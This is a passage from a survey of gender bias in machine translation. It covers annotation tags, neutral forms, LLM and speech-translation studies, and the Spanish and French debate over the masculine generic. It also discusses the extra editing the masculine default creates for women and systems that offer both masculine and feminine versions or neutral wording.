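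Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, trained translators from scratch with a gender annotation on every English word. They prepared the training data in three steps:

1. A morphological tagger marks each word of the existing translation as feminine, masculine, neuter or unknown.
2. A word-alignment program links the words of the translation to the English words.
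3. Each English word receives the gender of the word linked to it.

The annotations cover nouns for both people and things, and the words that agree with them. In Latvian, the system translates "injury" as *trauma* when it is marked as feminine and as *ievainojums* when it is marked as masculine. The researchers also randomly replaced some annotations with "unknown" and included a second copy of the data with every annotation set to "unknown", so that the system could still translate without gender information.

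When translating a new sentence, the system has no finished translation to take the genders from. A coreference tool therefore looks for a gendered pronoun in the English and passes its gender to the noun it refers to. Every other word stays "unknown", including the second person. Stafanovičs and colleagues compared two such tools, from AllenNLP and Hugging Face, with the correct genders from WinoMT. All accuracies are in per cent:

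| Target language | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, known gender | Accuracy, AllenNLP | Accuracy, Hugging Face | ΔS, known gender | ΔS, AllenNLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7 | 89.0 | 81.5 | 77.6 | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| French | 48.6 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| Latvian | 27.9 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 10.3 | 18.6 |
| Lithuanian | 38.0 | 52.8 | 47.2 | 43.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 32.3 | 55.9 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 14.0 | 15.2 |

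Using AllenNLP instead of the correct genders lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 7.5 points, and using Hugging Face lowered it by 4.1 to 13.7. The tools' errors also brought back stereotypes. In German, supplying the correct gender reduced ΔS from 14.4 to 1.7, but using AllenNLP reduced it only to 11.1. Because the translator relied little on stereotypes when given the correct gender, most of the remaining gap came from the coreference tool, which was more accurate on stereotypical roles.

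Giving a system the person's gender did not guarantee the right form either. Stafanovičs and colleagues also trained a Latvian system on 22.7 million sentence pairs, about five times as many as they used for the one in the table. It used a feminine noun for 19.8 per cent of the women without gender annotations, and for only 49.5 per cent with correct annotations.

General translation quality barely suffered when every annotation was set to "unknown". BLEU scores differed from those of the original systems by −0.4 to +0.4 points, and only the loss in Russian was statistically significant. BLEU rose by 1.8 to 4.5 points when genders were taken from the reference translations. No working system has access to those genders, but the gain shows that information about grammatical gender can improve translation.

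The method assumes that a person's gender matches the noun's grammatical gender, which Stafanovičs and colleagues call a heuristic. The French noun *victime* (victim) is feminine even when it refers to a man, so marking him as masculine could push the system towards the ungrammatical *le victime*. The researchers did not test such nouns, or measure whether annotating one person changed the grammatical gender used for the other.

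### Tags for neutral forms

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a tag could produce a gender that the target language does not yet have. Speakers have proposed several neutral forms, such as Spanish nouns ending in *-e* or *-x*, but none is generally accepted, so the researchers used placeholders for a neutral article and noun ending, plus a neutral possessive in German. A developer could later replace these with a real convention.

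They added neutral sentences to the fine-tuning data, such as "The trainer finished their work", and tested the systems on 1,826 WinoMT sentences rewritten with "they":

| Fine-tuning data | German accuracy | German ΔL2 | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | – | 4.2 | – |
| No tags | 13.5 | 28.8 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Tag and pronoun | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.4 | 25.1 |
| Tag only | 23.0 | 39.6 | 32.1 | 27.5 |
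| Two people | 20.2 | 18.7 | 38.8 | 10.0 |
| Pairs of job titles | 19.4 | 4.4 | 56.5 | 0.7 |

In Spanish, tagged pairs of job titles worked best and almost never caused the system to copy the neutral form to the second person in the sentence. In German, the most accurate system made this error far more often than the original did. The possessive probably explains part of the difference. The German training data had a special neutral possessive, which signals gender even without a tag, while the Spanish *su* does not.

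Even the best result is well below the accuracy for masculine and feminine forms. The systems had to build neutral versions of job titles they had never seen in that form. The placeholders also left out adjectives and participles, which a complete neutral convention would need to inflect.

### Language models and coreference

The systems from 2020 encode the whole source sentence before they generate the translation. Most current language models are decoder-only, so they process the instruction, source and translation as one continuous text. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna et al., March 2026) tested three such models on English–Italian: Llama 2, TowerBase (Llama 2 after further training) and TowerInstruct (TowerBase after a second stage of training). All three have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so they are far behind today's strongest models.

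They used the 3,888 WinoMT sentences and the same two further tests as in their Spanish and German study, with "he"/"she" pairs and with "they". The last three rows are older encoder–decoder translators, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, women in anti-stereotypical roles | Pairs correct | Masculine after "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
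| TowerBase | 78.4 | 22.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9 | 52.0 | 40.9 | 36.7 | 75.2 |
| OPUS-MT | 70.1 | 20.6 | 9.2 | 6.1 | – |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 24.2 | 30.2 | – |
| mBART | 83.2 | 46.5 | 35.9 | 38.5 | – |

Instruction tuning, the second stage, improved accuracy on women and weakened the masculine default. TowerInstruct also got about three times as many pairs right as TowerBase. Its correct pairs were split almost evenly between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men, whereas 77.4 per cent of TowerBase's involved jobs associated with women. mBART, a much older design, still got slightly more pairs right than TowerInstruct.

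TowerInstruct's lower accuracy on men may partly be a measurement problem. The scoring program counted a translation as an error whenever it could not identify a gender, which happened in 12.8 per cent of TowerInstruct's translations and 9.4 per cent of Llama 2's.

Testing pairs rules out systems that ignore the pronoun, but not systems that apply its gender to everyone. A translator that made both the farmer and the tailor feminine after "she", and both masculine after "he", would get every pair right. To look for this inside the models, Manna and colleagues measured attention from each translated job title to the feminine pronoun, meaning the weight the model gives the pronoun while producing the title. In TowerInstruct's two most responsive attention heads, the weight was 0.19 and 0.16 for the person the pronoun referred to, and 0.04 and 0.03 for the other person.

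This suggests that the model uses the pronoun selectively. The evidence is indirect, because attention weights do not show what caused the output. The comparison also covers only 195 pairs that each model had translated correctly. Counting the second person's gender in the translations, as L2 does, would test this more directly.

### Following people through real sentences

WinoMT sentences are short and artificial. For ConGA, also from March 2026, Rescigno and colleagues annotated English sentences from TED talks and their Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART. Each person or group has a number, so an annotator can find and check every word that refers to them.

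A trained linguist placed 1,559 gender tags on the English text: 356 masculine, 294 feminine and 909 ambiguous. The Italian translations have about half as many tags, because Italian often omits pronouns and many of its words do not show gender. When the Italian did mark a person's gender, the results were:

| Gender in English | Gender in Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Masculine | 173 | 165 |
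| Masculine | Feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Feminine | Feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine | Masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Ambiguous | Masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous | Feminine | 35 | 29 |

From these counts, TowerInstruct was right for 93 per cent of women and all men, and mBART for 78 per cent of women and 99 per cent of men. These figures are much higher than on WinoMT, probably because the talks contain clearer cues than a single pronoun and fewer job titles chosen for their stereotypes. They also exclude people whose gender the Italian did not show.

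The published scores look much worse. For TowerInstruct, Rescigno and colleagues report 31.8 per cent precision and 48.6 per cent recall on masculine forms, and 49.5 and 35.4 per cent on feminine ones. Precision counts a gendered translation as wrong if the source leaves the person's gender ambiguous, although the translation is valid under the guidelines. Recall counts a person as missed if the Italian has no gendered word for them, even when Italian grammar requires none. The scores therefore combine real errors with bias on ambiguous sources and ordinary differences between the languages.

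The annotation can also show when a system switches gender partway through a sentence. One speaker says that many women she worked with had to leave once they got married, "because the husbands wouldn't let them work". Both systems correctly used the feminine *sposate* for "married", but then used *li*, the masculine "them", for the same women instead of *le*. The masculine noun for "husbands" may have influenced the pronoun, or the systems may have defaulted to the masculine.

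### When the speaker's gender is not in the words

Coreference resolution cannot show whether "I am a teacher" should be *soy profesor* or *soy profesora* in Spanish, because "I" identifies the person but not the person's gender. A system that translates speech can also use the speaker's voice as information.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci et al., 2025) studied how speech translation models use the speaker's voice when translating English into Spanish, French and Italian. The models had learned a general preference for masculine forms, rather than just repeating each word's most common gender in the training data. The sound of the voice could override this preference. The more accurate model used first-person pronouns to link gendered words to the speaker, a form of coreference. It drew on information across the sound spectrum, not mainly on pitch.

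*Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues) found that traditional encoder–decoder models capture the speaker's gender, but newer architectures do not. A developer who replaces an older system with a newer one may therefore unintentionally change how first-person speech is inflected.

### Correcting verbs in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati

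In Hindi, even "I went" depends on the speaker's gender: a man says *gaya* and a woman *gayi*. In September 2026, researchers led by Chandresh Kumar Maurya at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore announced HGAST (Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation), a program that corrects such verbs in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati after another system has translated the English speech. According to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), it works in four steps:

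1. Detect the speaker's gender from the voice.
2. Examine the sentence structure to find the verb form that this gender requires.
3. Substitute verified words with a controlled language model.
4. Check that the meaning, grammar and structure have not otherwise changed.

Like lattice rescoring, HGAST leaves the original translation system unchanged. Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports that, for female speakers, its accuracy reaches up to 98.88 per cent in Hindi and 100 per cent in Marathi. The team does not appear to have published a paper on HGAST, so it is hard to judge these figures or know how often the program wrongly changes correct verbs.

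The second step matters because the verb in many Hindi past-tense sentences agrees with the object rather than the speaker. Both men and women say *maine khana khaya* ("I ate food"), because *khana* (food) is masculine. A bias-mitigation program that changed *khaya* to the feminine *khayi* for a woman would make the sentence ungrammatical.

The same rule can hide someone else's gender. *Usne khana khaya* means both "he ate food" and "she ate food", so a grammatical translation can lose the gender given by the English pronoun. In *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026), annotators marked even a fluent translation as a failure if a Hindi reader could not tell the person's gender. Most of the gain came from choosing among several translations by whether they preserved gender, while choosing by quality alone hardly helped. Even so, accuracy on the target sentences was only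 29.2 per cent with a GPT model and 31.7 per cent with one from Sarvam, an Indian company.

### Asking the speaker

The main objection to detecting gender from the voice is that a person's voice does not determine how they want to be described. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* warns that relying only on vocal features can be unsuitable or even harmful for some users, and Bansal and colleagues accept that the approach is not a general solution for transgender people and children. If a system classifies a transgender woman's voice as male and chooses masculine forms, its output can have correct grammatical agreement and still misgender her.

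*Streaming Speaker Change Detection and Gender Classification for Transducer-Based Multi-Talker Speech Translation* (2025) reports 98.9 per cent accuracy in classifying speakers' gender during translation into five languages, including Hindi. This high average does not answer the objection, because it would not show whether the remaining errors fall mostly on people for whom voice is a poor guide to gender.

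The alternative is to let speakers state which forms they want. Bansal and colleagues offer a masculine and a feminine mode alongside an automatic one that uses the voice. *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models* (Gaido, Fucci and colleagues, 2023) proposes a single model that developers can control with information about the speaker's gender. Asking is also the only option when written text gives no clue to the person's gender. But a choice between masculine and feminine does not help speakers who want neither, and an automatic mode that is on by default still guesses for everyone who does not change it.

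A system given the speaker's gender may still wrongly apply it to other people. In Hindi, a woman would say "My brother went, and I went too" as *mera bhai gaya, aur main bhi gayi*, with a masculine verb for her brother and a feminine one for herself. Saunders and colleagues point out that a single gender tag for the whole sentence cannot represent this difference. A test that checks only the words referring to the speaker would miss the error if the system used *gayi* for the brother too.

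## The masculine default: grammar or bias

When the source text doesn't specify a person's gender, most translation systems use the masculine. Whether this is a fault depends on an older dispute about the masculine generic. Its defenders hold that the masculine is neutral and includes women, while its critics reply that readers take it to mean men.

### The argument from grammar

The Real Academia Española (2020), which publishes the standard grammar of Spanish, defended the masculine generic in a report on whether the Spanish constitution uses inclusive language well, a question Spain's deputy prime minister had asked. The Academy argued that the masculine is the unmarked form, which speakers use when they are not distinguishing between men and women, especially in the plural. On this view, *los pasajeros del avión* ("the passengers on the plane") includes the female passengers and does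 not make them invisible.

The best argument for treating the masculine default as grammar comes from agreement. If a man and a woman live together, they live *juntos* ("together", masculine plural). The same rule applies to nouns for things. Article 7 of Spain's constitution requires of trade unions that *su estructura interna y funcionamiento deberán ser democráticos* ("their internal structure and operation must be democratic"). *Estructura* is feminine and *funcionamiento* is masculine, and the adjective that describes both is masculine. Neither noun refers to a person, so the masculine can be a purely grammatical choice. A debiasing method that discouraged *democráticos* here would make the grammar worse without reducing bias.

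The Academy also limits the rule in ways that matter a great deal for translation. *El alcalde* ("the mayor") includes women in a general statement about what mayors do, but means a particular man in *Ayer me entrevisté con el alcalde* ("I met the mayor yesterday"). Likewise, *el detenido* ("the detainee") covers anyone under arrest in the constitution, but only a man in "The detainee refused to testify".

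Most test sentences are of this second kind. "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair" is about a particular mechanic. By the Academy's own account, a Spanish reader would understand *el mecánico* to mean a man. The translation is grammatical and may be true, but the masculine is a guess here, not a neutral form. The defence works for mixed groups and for sentences such as "Every patient should have a doctor".

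### What readers understand

Psychologists have tested whether readers take the masculine as neutral. In *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (2008), Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues showed people a sentence about a group, such as "The spies came out", then one that mentioned "one of the women" or "one of the men", and asked whether the second sensibly continued the first. In English, participants' answers followed stereotypes. For example, they expected beauticians to be women. In French and German, the masculine plural made participants expect men, even for beauticians.

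*Gauging the Impact of Gender Grammaticization in Different Languages* describes another French experiment, which used pairs such as *tante* ("aunt") and *infirmiers* ("nurses", masculine). Participants had to decide whether the relative could belong to the group. They said yes more often, and faster, when the relative was a man.

A third method tests memory. In 2001, Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun asked 90 German speakers to name three celebrities in each of four fields, including sport and politics. Participants named more women when the instructions used an inclusive form, which mentions both sexes, than when they used the masculine, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, someone given an inclusive form would name more women than someone given the masculine about two times in three. With so few participants, the 95 per cent confidence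 interval was wide, running from 0.14 (a very small effect) to 1.04 (a large one).

*Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that twelve laboratories repeated the experiment with 2,697 people and found the effect again. It persisted after the analysis controlled for participants' sex and for how many women participants believed each field contained. But the inclusive forms also led people to think of more women than a neutral control wording did, so part of the effect may come from inclusive forms reminding people of women rather than from the masculine steering them towards men.

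Results for pronouns are less consistent. Redl, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun*, studied the Dutch *zijn* ("his") in sentences like "Everyone was tying his shoelaces", followed by a sentence about either a woman or a man. An earlier eye-tracking study of the same pronoun had found no male bias. In the new one, with 120 participants, the masculine pronoun slowed reading about women only among male readers, and only when the activity had no gender stereotype. Another 80 participants judged whether the sentences made sense, and their judgments showed no bias.

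This may be because "everyone" had already introduced a mixed group, and because Dutch speakers also use masculine pronouns for many objects, such as bicycles. For nouns that name people's roles, Redl and colleagues consider the evidence of male bias overwhelming in the languages studied so far.

These experiments measure what people think of, not which forms a language allows, so they do not show that *los pasajeros* is ungrammatical. They count against the Academy's further claim that the masculine leaves women just as visible, because that claim is about readers. The Academy supports it by appealing to the linguistic intuition of Spanish speakers. The experiments tested other languages, so they are indirect evidence about Spanish, but one of those languages, French, has a very similar system.

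### Correctness varies and changes

The acceptable job title for a woman differs from language to language. In Spanish, the Academy accepts saying that a woman qualified as either *abogado del Estado* (state lawyer, masculine) or *abogada del Estado* (feminine). In Dutch, feminine job titles are becoming rarer, and the national railway company dropped them to be more inclusive. A system that learned to add feminine endings wherever possible would follow one idea of fairness in Spanish but go against another in Dutch.

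German speakers disagree about how to spell gender-inclusive nouns. One recent form puts an asterisk between *Schüler* ("pupils") and the feminine ending *-innen* to include people of every gender. In December 2023, the Council for German Orthography declined to add such special characters to standard spelling. According to Brohmer and colleagues, the council has treated the older form *DoktorInnen*, with a capital I inside the word, as a departure from the norm but not as wrong in itself.

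*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) reports that German speakers consulted about a style guide also disagreed about the asterisk. Some wanted it, while others objected that it was not standard. A grammar checker that follows the council would mark the asterisk as an error, even though some readers prefer it.

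People can also change norms deliberately. Redl and colleagues note that the generic "he" declined in English partly through deliberate effort, although the Academy says that successful changes in Spanish have arisen spontaneously among speakers. An evaluation that fixes one set of correct forms will therefore go out of date.

Russian causes the most trouble for existing tests. The ordinary word for a doctor, *vrach*, is masculine. There is a feminine form, *vrachikha*, but Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that it sounds rude. Russian speakers therefore call a woman *vrach* and often show her gender on the verb, as in *vrach skazala* ("the doctor said", with a feminine verb), though some use masculine forms throughout.

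WinoMT looks only at the noun, so it counts *vrach skazala* as an error when the doctor is a woman. Suppose a test has 100 men and 100 women, and 40 of the women have jobs without an acceptable feminine title. A system that writes perfect Russian would get these scores:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, men | 100% |
| Accuracy, women | 60% |
| Accuracy, overall | 80% |
| F1, masculine | 83.3 |
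| F1, feminine | 75.0 |
| ΔG | 8.3 |

The test would report a bias against women in a system that had made no mistakes. A system that used the insulting form *vrachikha* for a female doctor would score better, and a developer who tuned a model to raise its score would push it toward such forms. To allow for this, Staliūnaitė and colleagues added a list of the affected job titles to WinoMT. A fuller solution would also check the verb, which often shows the person's gender in Russian.

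### Six language models answering in French

The dispute also affects how researchers measure bias in ordinary chatbot answers. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, gave everyday French questions to six language models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They removed questions about specific people and counted an answer as biased if it contained at least one masculine generic, such as *utilisateur* ("user") for a user of any gender.

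In the first experiment, the 10,000 questions, such as one about how some medicines cause weight gain, contained no masculine generics. In the second, all 4,556 questions contained a masculine generic, as in "What are the requirements to become a lifeguard (*sauveteur*)?" For comparison, Doyen and Todirascu also analysed French answers written by people, from a Wikipedia help forum and the Open Assistant project.

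| Answers | Biased, all answers | Biased, answers that mention people |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, questions without masculine generics | 27.6% | 69–76% |
| Six models, questions with masculine generics | 78.6% | 92–96% |
| People, Wikipedia forum | 30.9% | 72.8% |
| People, Open Assistant | 22.9% | 73.9% |

Roughly two thirds of the rise from about 28 to 79 per cent occurred because questions about people get answers about people. The published rates imply that about 38 per cent of answers mentioned people in the first experiment and about 83 per cent in the second. If the rate among those answers had stayed at its first average of 73 per cent, the overall figure would still have risen to about 61 per cent. The rest of the rise may reflect the models' tendency to copy the wording of the question. For example, an answer about how to become a *sauveteur* can hardly avoid repeating the word.

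This measure largely treats a grammatical convention as bias. An answer that follows the traditional rules of French counts as biased almost whenever it refers to people in general with a noun that has both masculine and feminine forms. When the models mentioned people, they followed this convention about as often as the human writers did, as one would expect of systems that had learned it. Doyen and Todirascu justify the word "bias" by citing the psychological experiments. Readers who accept those results can take the figures as a measure of exposure to a misleading form, while those who side with the Academy will see only how often the models wrote normal French.

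Some of the counted words are doubtful on either view. The 15 most common nouns in the first experiment include *parent*, *humain* ("human") and *médecin* ("doctor"), which together make up about 11 per cent of that list's occurrences. The Real Academia Española itself cites *parents* as a French word that covers a mother and a father without using the word for "father". In the second experiment, *monsieur* is among the most common nouns, although people normally use it to address a man.

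The measure also does not test for stereotypes. It counts *ingénieurs* for engineers and *infirmiers* for nurses equally. So if feminine plurals did not count, a model that used the masculine for everyone would score worse than one that used the masculine for all engineers and the feminine for all nurses.

Grammatical errors can improve a model's fairness score when an evaluation checks only for inclusive endings. Llama 3 used more inclusive forms than any other model, and Doyen and Todirascu rank it as the fairest of the six, but some of these forms were wrong. The model addressed a teacher as *Monsieur(e)*, although the feminine counterpart of *Monsieur* is *Madame*, and it gave *Mari(e)* for "husband/wife", although the French word for "wife" is *femme*.

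### The work of correcting translations

Editing time is evidence that does not depend on which side is right about the grammar. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) asked 88 people to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. They used six samples of 250 translated sentences. One person edited each sentence to refer to women, and another edited it to refer to men. No participant edited the same sentence twice or knew the study's purpose beforehand.

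Professional translators edited five of the samples, and Italian secondary-school students edited the sixth. Times are in hours and minutes for all 250 sentences:

| Sample | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear in the English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, speaker's gender ambiguous | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
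| Italian, ambiguous biographies | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, ambiguous biographies | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| German, ambiguous biographies | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, ambiguous biographies, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 221 | 64 |

Feminine versions took about twice as long to edit as masculine ones and needed about three times as many edits (12.7 per 100 words, compared with 4.0). The students' results isolate the effect of gender best because the students changed almost nothing but gendered words, while the professionals also improved the style.

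In the first sample, the English contained a cue such as "she", so translating a woman in the masculine was wrong. Editing for women still took 36 per cent longer. In the other samples, Google's masculine forms did not contradict the source, and many defenders of the masculine default would call them correct. But a woman who used Google to translate her own biography would still have had to change almost every sentence, while a man could have left most of his unchanged.

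The masculine default therefore creates extra work for women even if it is grammatically correct. This work does not show that the system relied on stereotypes, since a system that used the masculine for everyone would create the same work, and one that used the feminine for everyone would shift it to men. The work arises because the system offers only one form when the source allows two, which is why some developers offer both or use neutral wording.

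Savoldi and colleagues also estimated who would pay for the extra editing. Under one common scheme, the price depends on how many changes the text needs. Editing about 5,600 words of Italian would cost €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine one. This gap depends on a threshold, because the rate rises at 10 edits per 100 words and the feminine texts averaged 10.9. If the translator receives a fixed price per word, the customer pays the same for both versions and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

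The gap in BLEU scores between feminine and masculine versions correlated only weakly with the gaps in edits (−0.19) and editing time (−0.18), so this automatic measure hardly reflected the difference in editing effort. Every test sentence contained gendered words for people, so the average difference would be smaller in ordinary text. The study also covers only one translation system, as it was in 2024.

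### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from using one score for several different faults. An evaluator can separate them by asking three questions about each output, in this order:

1. Is the form well formed in the target language, as its speakers currently use it?
2. Does it contradict anything the source establishes about the person?
3. If the language and the source permit more than one form, does the system's choice follow a stereotype?

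| Source | Output | Well formed? | Contradicts the source? | Follows a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor (a woman) is tired. | *La doctora está cansado.* | No | Partly, in the adjective | Not yet relevant |
| The doctor said she was tired. | *El médico dijo que estaba cansado.* | Yes | Yes, if "she" is the doctor | Not yet relevant |
| The doctor said she was tired. | *Vrach skazala, chto ustala.* (Russian) | Yes | No | No, the noun is the usual one |
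| The professor is tired. | *El profesor está cansado.* | Yes | No, but it adds a gender | One sentence cannot show this |

Answering the third question requires many sentences about different jobs. Suppose one system uses the masculine for 90 per cent of engineers and 90 per cent of nurses, and another uses it for 90 per cent of engineers and 10 per cent of nurses. Only the second follows a job stereotype, although it uses the feminine for half the people overall. The first has a strong masculine default, which defenders and critics of the masculine generic will judge differently. An evaluator should therefore report the overall share of masculine forms separately from the difference between jobs.

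The systems tested so far do not use the masculine equally often for every job, so grammar alone cannot explain their choices. In Murillo and colleagues' Basque test, for example, GPT-5's choices partly followed the share of women in each job. A purely grammatical default would apply to nurses as often as to engineers.

Human usage also shows this pattern. The Real Academia Española notes that *los enfermeros* seldom includes female nurses, because most nurses have traditionally been women. A Spanish translator who writes *las enfermeras* for "the nurses" is following both established usage and a stereotype.

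## Offering both forms or neutral wording

When the source leaves a person's gender open, a translation system does not have to guess. It can show a masculine and a feminine version and let the user choose, or it can reword the sentence so that nothing in it marks the person's gender. Some writers also use new endings that are neither masculine nor feminine. These remedies place different demands on the grammar, as Spanish translations of "The students are tired" show:

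| Remedy | Spanish | What the grammar requires |
|---|---|---|
| Both forms | *Los alumnos están cansados.* / *Las alumnas están cansadas.* | The article, noun and adjective change together |
| Collective noun | *El alumnado está cansado.* | The article, verb and adjective become singular to match the new noun |
| New ending | *Les alumnes están cansades.* | The article, noun and adjective all take forms outside standard Spanish |

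In the second row, *cansado* is masculine because *alumnado* ("student body") is a masculine noun, whoever the students are. Neutral wording replaces a noun whose gender depends on the people it refers to with one whose gender is fixed. The sentence still has grammatical gender, because other words must agree with the new noun.

### Two versions or eight

Garg and colleagues at Apple use the example "The secretary was angry with the boss," in which either person could be a man or a woman. Earlier methods, including those that Kuczmarski and Johnson (2018) and Johnson (2020) described for Google Translate, give two translations of the whole sentence, one with everyone masculine and one with everyone feminine. Neither translation fits a female secretary and a male boss.

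Each additional ambiguous person doubles the number of versions, so *n* people require 2ⁿ. With three people, as in "The secretary was angry with the boss and the lawyer", there are eight:

| Secretary | Boss | Lawyer | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | Man | *El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe y el abogado.* |
| Man | Man | Woman | *El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe y la abogada.* |
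| Man | Woman | Man | *El secretario estaba enojado con la jefa y el abogado.* |
| Man | Woman | Woman | *El secretario estaba enojado con la jefa y la abogada.* |
| Woman | Man | Man | *La secretaria estaba enojada con el jefe y el abogado.* |
| Woman | Man | Woman | *La secretaria estaba enojada con el jefe y la abogada.* |
| Woman | Woman | Man | *La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa y el abogado.* |
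| Woman | Woman | Woman | *La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa y la abogada.* |

A system that works on whole sentences offers only the first and last rows. Garg and colleagues' system instead writes one translation that contains both forms wherever they differ:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa) y (el abogado / la abogada).

This translation has four pairs but only three people. If users could set each pair separately, half of the 16 possible sentences would be ungrammatical, such as those beginning *El secretario estaba enojada*. The system therefore links every pair to a person in the English sentence, so choosing a woman as the secretary changes both *secretario* and *enojado*.

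### Linking each ending to a person

Garg and colleagues create training data by adding these pairs to ordinary translations, in four steps:

1. A language model labels each person in the English sentence as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. If a lawyer fights to keep "his child" safe from a judge, "his" settles the lawyer's gender but leaves the child and the judge open.
2. A translation model or GPT-3.5 rewrites the existing translation twice, making all the ambiguous people masculine and then feminine.
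3. A program compares the two versions and groups the words that differ into pairs.
4. Another language model links each pair to a person.

They then trained a translation model to write the pairs and links itself, with no extra running time. The loss has a second term that teaches it the links:

*L* = *L*_translation − (*λ*/*k*) Σᵢ log *P*(*m*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of pairs, *a*ᵢ is the English word for the right person, and *m*ᵢ is the point between the two forms of pair *i*. *P*(*m*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) is the weight that one chosen attention head gives to that English word at that point. A weight of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while a weight of 0.1 adds 2.30, so training increases the weight on the word for the right person. The constant *λ* sets how much the links matter relative to the translation.

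Some test sentences had one to three people whose gender was ambiguous, and others made everyone's gender clear. Precision measures how often the system's offers of alternatives were appropriate, and recall measures how often it offered them for ambiguous sentences. The BLEU gap is the difference in BLEU score between masculine and feminine versions.

| Target language | Precision | Recall | Pairs linked to the right person | BLEU gap | General BLEU |
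|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 10.4 → 1.0 | 26.0 → 26.0 |
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 94.2% | 8.6 → 0.8 | 31.6 → 31.6 |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 8.1 → 0.8 | 46.3 → 45.8 |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 12.5 → 1.1 | 44.6 → 44.1 |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 94.6% | 11.6 → 3.2 | 27.9 → 27.6 |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 91.0% | 5.3 → 1.5 | 25.6 → 24.9 |

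The method greatly reduced the gap between masculine and feminine versions and lowered BLEU by at most 0.7 points on general text. The system got 5 to 9 per cent of the links wrong, and this error rate is the closest thing to a measure of agreement. A wrong link shows only when the people differ in gender, because every pair switches together in the all-masculine and all-feminine versions. If the system linked *enojado/enojada* to the boss, a user who chose a female secretary and a male boss would get *La secretaria estaba enojado con el jefe*. Offering only two versions therefore avoids these errors, but with three people of ambiguous gender it leaves out six of the eight valid translations.

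Only 62.4 per cent of the Spanish pairs matched those in the human reference. Differences in wording probably explain many of the mismatches, since a correct *médico/médica* does not match *doctor/doctora* in the reference. When the four-step method started from the reference translation, 88.1 per cent of the pairs matched.

Developers also have to balance missing versions against faulty ones. GATE, an earlier program, had a precision of 95 per cent but a recall of 40 per cent when rewriting Spanish from masculine to feminine. Garg and colleagues' method raised recall to 69.2 per cent but lowered precision to 89.6 per cent.

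### What translation products offered in 2025

*Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) gives examples from popular products. Google Translate tended to offer masculine and feminine variants in Spanish but only a masculine translation in Icelandic, which has less training data. It never offered a neutral variant of a gendered adjective. Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT used the masculine when simply asked to translate, and gave neutral wording only when the user added a reminder that gender is not binary. These are a few examples from 2025, and the developers have since released newer models.

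Showing masculine and feminine versions works when a user is there to choose between them, but a company that automatically translates thousands of product pages needs a single version of each sentence. Offering two forms also does not help people who want neither. Neutral wording can provide a single version that also suits these people.

### Neutral translation in four languages

A neutral translation is useful only where the source is neutral too. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio et al., 2025) introduces mGeNTE, a test set for checking whether language models can tell when neutral wording is appropriate. It has 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages: Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half of the sentences leave gender open and call for neutral wording, while the rest contain a cue such as "he" or "Mrs" and call for gendered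 forms.

Professional translators wrote neutral reference translations for all the sentences. For "pensioners", a German translator replaced *die Rentner* with *die Menschen in Rente* ("people in retirement"), and a Spanish translator replaced *los pensionistas* with *las personas pensionistas*. Another Spanish version begins *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* ("There are pensioners who are in favour"). This wording avoids the gendered article but turns a statement about pensioners in general into one about some of them.

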